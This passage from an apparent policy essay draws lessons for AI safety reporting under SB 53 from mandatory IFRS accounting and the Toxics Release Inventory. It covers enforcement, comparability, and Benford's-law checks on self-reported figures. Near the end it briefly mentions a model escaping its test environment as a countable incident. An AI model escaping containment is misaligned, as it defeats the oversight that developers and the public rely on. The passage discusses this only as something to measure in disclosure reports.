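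The benefits appeared only in countries with strong legal enforcement and in countries where companies had good reasons to be transparent. Daske and colleagues explain that applying any accounting standard takes a lot of judgment, so a company that doesn't want to reveal more can adopt IFRS "merely as a label".

Companies that had voluntarily adopted IFRS years earlier also gained when it became compulsory, even though their own accounting standards hadn't changed. They might have benefited because investors could now compare them with more companies. If so, the gain should have been larger in industries where few companies had used IFRS before. The estimated difference was in that direction but too imprecise to count as evidence. The other likely explanation is that many countries tightened enforcement at the same time.

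#### Separating the standards from their enforcement

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, asked regulators, accountants and academics when 56 countries had substantially changed how they enforced financial reporting rules. Five countries (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom) had done so at about the time they introduced IFRS. The changes included creating new supervisory agencies and reviewing companies' accounts even when no one had complained.

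Liquidity rose by 18 to 23 percent in these five countries. Christensen and colleagues found little evidence of a gain in countries that adopted IFRS without changing enforcement, even those with strong legal systems. Liquidity also rose in Japan, which tightened enforcement without adopting IFRS. Christensen and colleagues concluded that the new standards by themselves had little effect on liquidity.

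Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, disagree and think the same evidence points to both the standards and their enforcement. *The Effects of Mandatory IFRS Adoption in the EU*, a research review by the accountants' institute ICAEW, says that some of the evidence is disputed but that the benefits were clearly uneven. Enforcement plainly mattered, but it is still uncertain how much the standards added.

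#### Whether the accounts became more comparable

Liquidity is only an indirect sign of comparability, so other researchers have tried to measure comparability directly. Yip and Young (2012), in *Does mandatory IFRS adoption improve information comparability?*, found that it improved across 17 European countries. The accounts of similar companies looked more alike, while those of different companies did not, which meets both parts of the accountants' definition.

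Cascino and Gassen (2015) reached a less favorable conclusion in *What drives the comparability effect of mandatory IFRS adoption?* They estimated a formula for how each company's accounts turn events, such as cash coming in, into reported profit. They then applied the formulas of two companies in the same industry to the same events. The closer the resulting profits, the more comparable the accounts, so profits of $10 million and $11 million indicate more comparable accounts than profits of $10 million and $15 million.

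Cascino and Gassen found that common accounting rules made company accounts only marginally more comparable across 29 countries. On one of their measures, a typical move toward common rules raised a pair of countries by 1.2 percentage points in the comparability ranking. To find out why, they read the 2006 accounts of 289 German and Italian companies. Most companies followed the measurement rules, but they were worse at providing the explanations the standards also required. In the larger sample, accounts became substantially more comparable only among companies with strong incentives to comply. The researchers judged those incentives by a company's auditor, the independence of its board and whether a government owned part of it. The improvement was also larger in countries with tighter enforcement.

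The new standards also made listed companies less comparable with private companies in the same country that kept the national rules. Something similar could happen in AI if only the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice adopted a common format.

#### Nine kinds of operating profit

Common standards can also leave important terms undefined for a long time. "Operating profit" is one of the most widely used figures in company accounts, but IFRS didn't define it. In 2024, the IFRS Foundation reported that its standard-setters had examined 100 companies and found that more than 60 reported an operating profit, calculated in at least nine ways. Suppose two companies each have $100 million in sales, $80 million in ordinary costs and a $5 million bill for closing a factory. One could report an operating profit of $20 million and the other $15 million.

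A new standard, IFRS 18, defines operating profit for financial years that begin in or after January 2027, more than 20 years after IFRS was introduced. Companies may still publish their own performance measures. If a measure relates to the income statement, the company will have to explain how it is calculated and how it relates to the required figures, and auditors will check it.

Each AI developer decides in its own way what counts as a "High" risk in its safety framework, so these ratings are hard to compare, as operating profit is when companies calculate it differently. Under an approach like that of IFRS 18, a developer could keep its own tests and ratings if it also ran one common test and explained how the results relate.

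### Pounds of toxic chemicals

In the 1980s, after a chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India, Congress required American factories to disclose their toxic emissions every year. The resulting Toxics Release Inventory, launched in 1988, is the best-known law of its kind, according to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012). It was supposed to reduce pollution by informing neighbors, consumers and activists, who would then pressure the companies.

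A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees and handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical, according to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015). The list had 581 chemicals when the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined a December 2006 rule that let more plants file a short form without detailed figures (*EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*). A fixed list of items therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will keep getting the same detail.

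Plants report their releases in pounds, so anyone can compare two plants' releases of toluene. Totals across chemicals are less informative, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. A plant that released 1,000 pounds of methanol and 10 pounds of lead could halve the methanol, double the lead and report that its total had fallen by almost half.

#### How companies responded

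Plants' reported releases to air fell by 57 percent, or 756 million pounds, between 2007 and 2019, according to EPA's *Air Releases*. To keep the years comparable, the agency counts only chemicals that plants had to report throughout the period. But the Clean Air Act also limits these emissions, and electric utilities drove the decrease, so the decrease doesn't show how much public disclosure contributed.

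Differences between companies are better evidence. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day emissions data became public went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This suggests that investors' reactions gave companies a reason to improve.

Investors can't be the only explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after the EPA expanded the list of chemicals, and found that plants owned by private firms, which have no public share price to protect, improved faster. Plants close to their company's headquarters also improved faster.

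Local newspapers may also put pressure on companies. The economist Campa compares two Chevron refineries whose emissions fell at different speeds between 2003 and 2009. The refinery in Contra Costa has several newspapers nearby, while the one in Jackson has only one within 20 miles. Campa's wider analysis finds that the local newspaper market affects companies' decisions about legal toxic emissions.

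Researchers have also used the inventory to study how toxic releases affect health. In *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, Currie and Schmieder (2008) combined it with birth and death records and linked toxic releases to lower birth weight and, for several chemicals, to more infant deaths. They could do this because thousands of plants had reported the same chemicals in the same unit.

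#### Whether the reported reductions were real

Plants estimate their own releases from readily available data, so a plant can improve its figures without reducing its pollution. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops.

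A mismatch doesn't prove that a plant misreported, because a monitor also picks up pollution from other sources. Benzene, for example, comes mostly from vehicles and other mobile sources, according to EPA's *National Air Quality and Emissions Trends Report, 1999*. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore ran a second test, which uses Benford's law, a pattern found in many large sets of figures. The probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 percent of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who guess or invent figures often fail to reproduce this pattern.

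If the monitor readings for a chemical show a similar decline in frequency from low to high first digits, the plants' reports should too. For lead and nitric acid they did not, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. Lead pollution may still have been falling, since the EPA's monitors recorded some of their most consistent improvements for lead in the 1990s. But the test casts doubt on the plants' own figures, which a neighbor would use to compare plants.

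Closer oversight seems to have made self-reported lead emissions data more accurate. In 2001, the EPA made a major change to how it oversees these emissions. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used Benford's law to compare reports from before and after the change, and found that accuracy had improved significantly.

A more recent paper, *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024), found no sign of widespread errors in the reports of 7,684 sites. But it tested each site's total releases, and adding chemicals together could hide errors in the figures for one of them.

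The EPA also checks for suspicious reports. According to its *TRI Data Quality*, it looks for plants that report a sudden large change, repeat the same quantities for more than two years, or give significantly different data to another EPA program. It can run these checks because all the detailed reports use the same form.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

SB 53 lists the topics developers must cover but sets no common unit of measurement, so their model reports resemble the accounts of companies that each define operating profit for themselves. Enforcement is also weaker than in the five countries where liquidity rose. California's attorney general can sue over a false statement, but SB 53 doesn't require any agency to review the reports routinely. A fine that depends on someone noticing a violation is probably less effective than a regulator that regularly reads the reports and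 asks questions.

Some of the success of these older regimes would be hard to repeat for AI. A factory releases toluene every year, and monitors outside the fence can measure whether the amount in the air has fallen. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because such events are rare or have never happened. Developers instead report test scores and expert judgments. Two honest developers could estimate the same risk very differently, with no event to show whose estimate was closer.

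Some relevant events can be counted, such as a model escaping its test environment. These counts can be misleading, because a developer that tests more will probably record more escapes. Emissions figures have a similar problem, since a large plant usually releases more than a small one, but readers can divide the pounds released by the plant's output. To allow a similar adjustment, AI developers would also have to publish the number and length of their test runs.

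A pound of toluene was the same amount in 2019 as in 2007, but AI tests become less useful as models improve. If AI regulators copied the EPA and compared only items reported every year, they could be left with tests that every model passes. They also couldn't take 20 years to define an important term. An AI standard would need a quick way to replace old tests, and the old and new tests would have to be run on the same models for a while so that readers could relate the two sets of results.

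Secrecy is also a harder problem for AI, because a criminal could learn a lot from the details of some AI tests but nothing useful from the number of pounds a factory releases. The argument that disclosure would help competitors is less convincing, since governments require companies to publish accounts even though these also reveal things rivals would like to know. But accounts and emissions reports mostly give results and leave out the methods behind a company's success, so they are a better precedent for publishing test scores than for publishing training methods.
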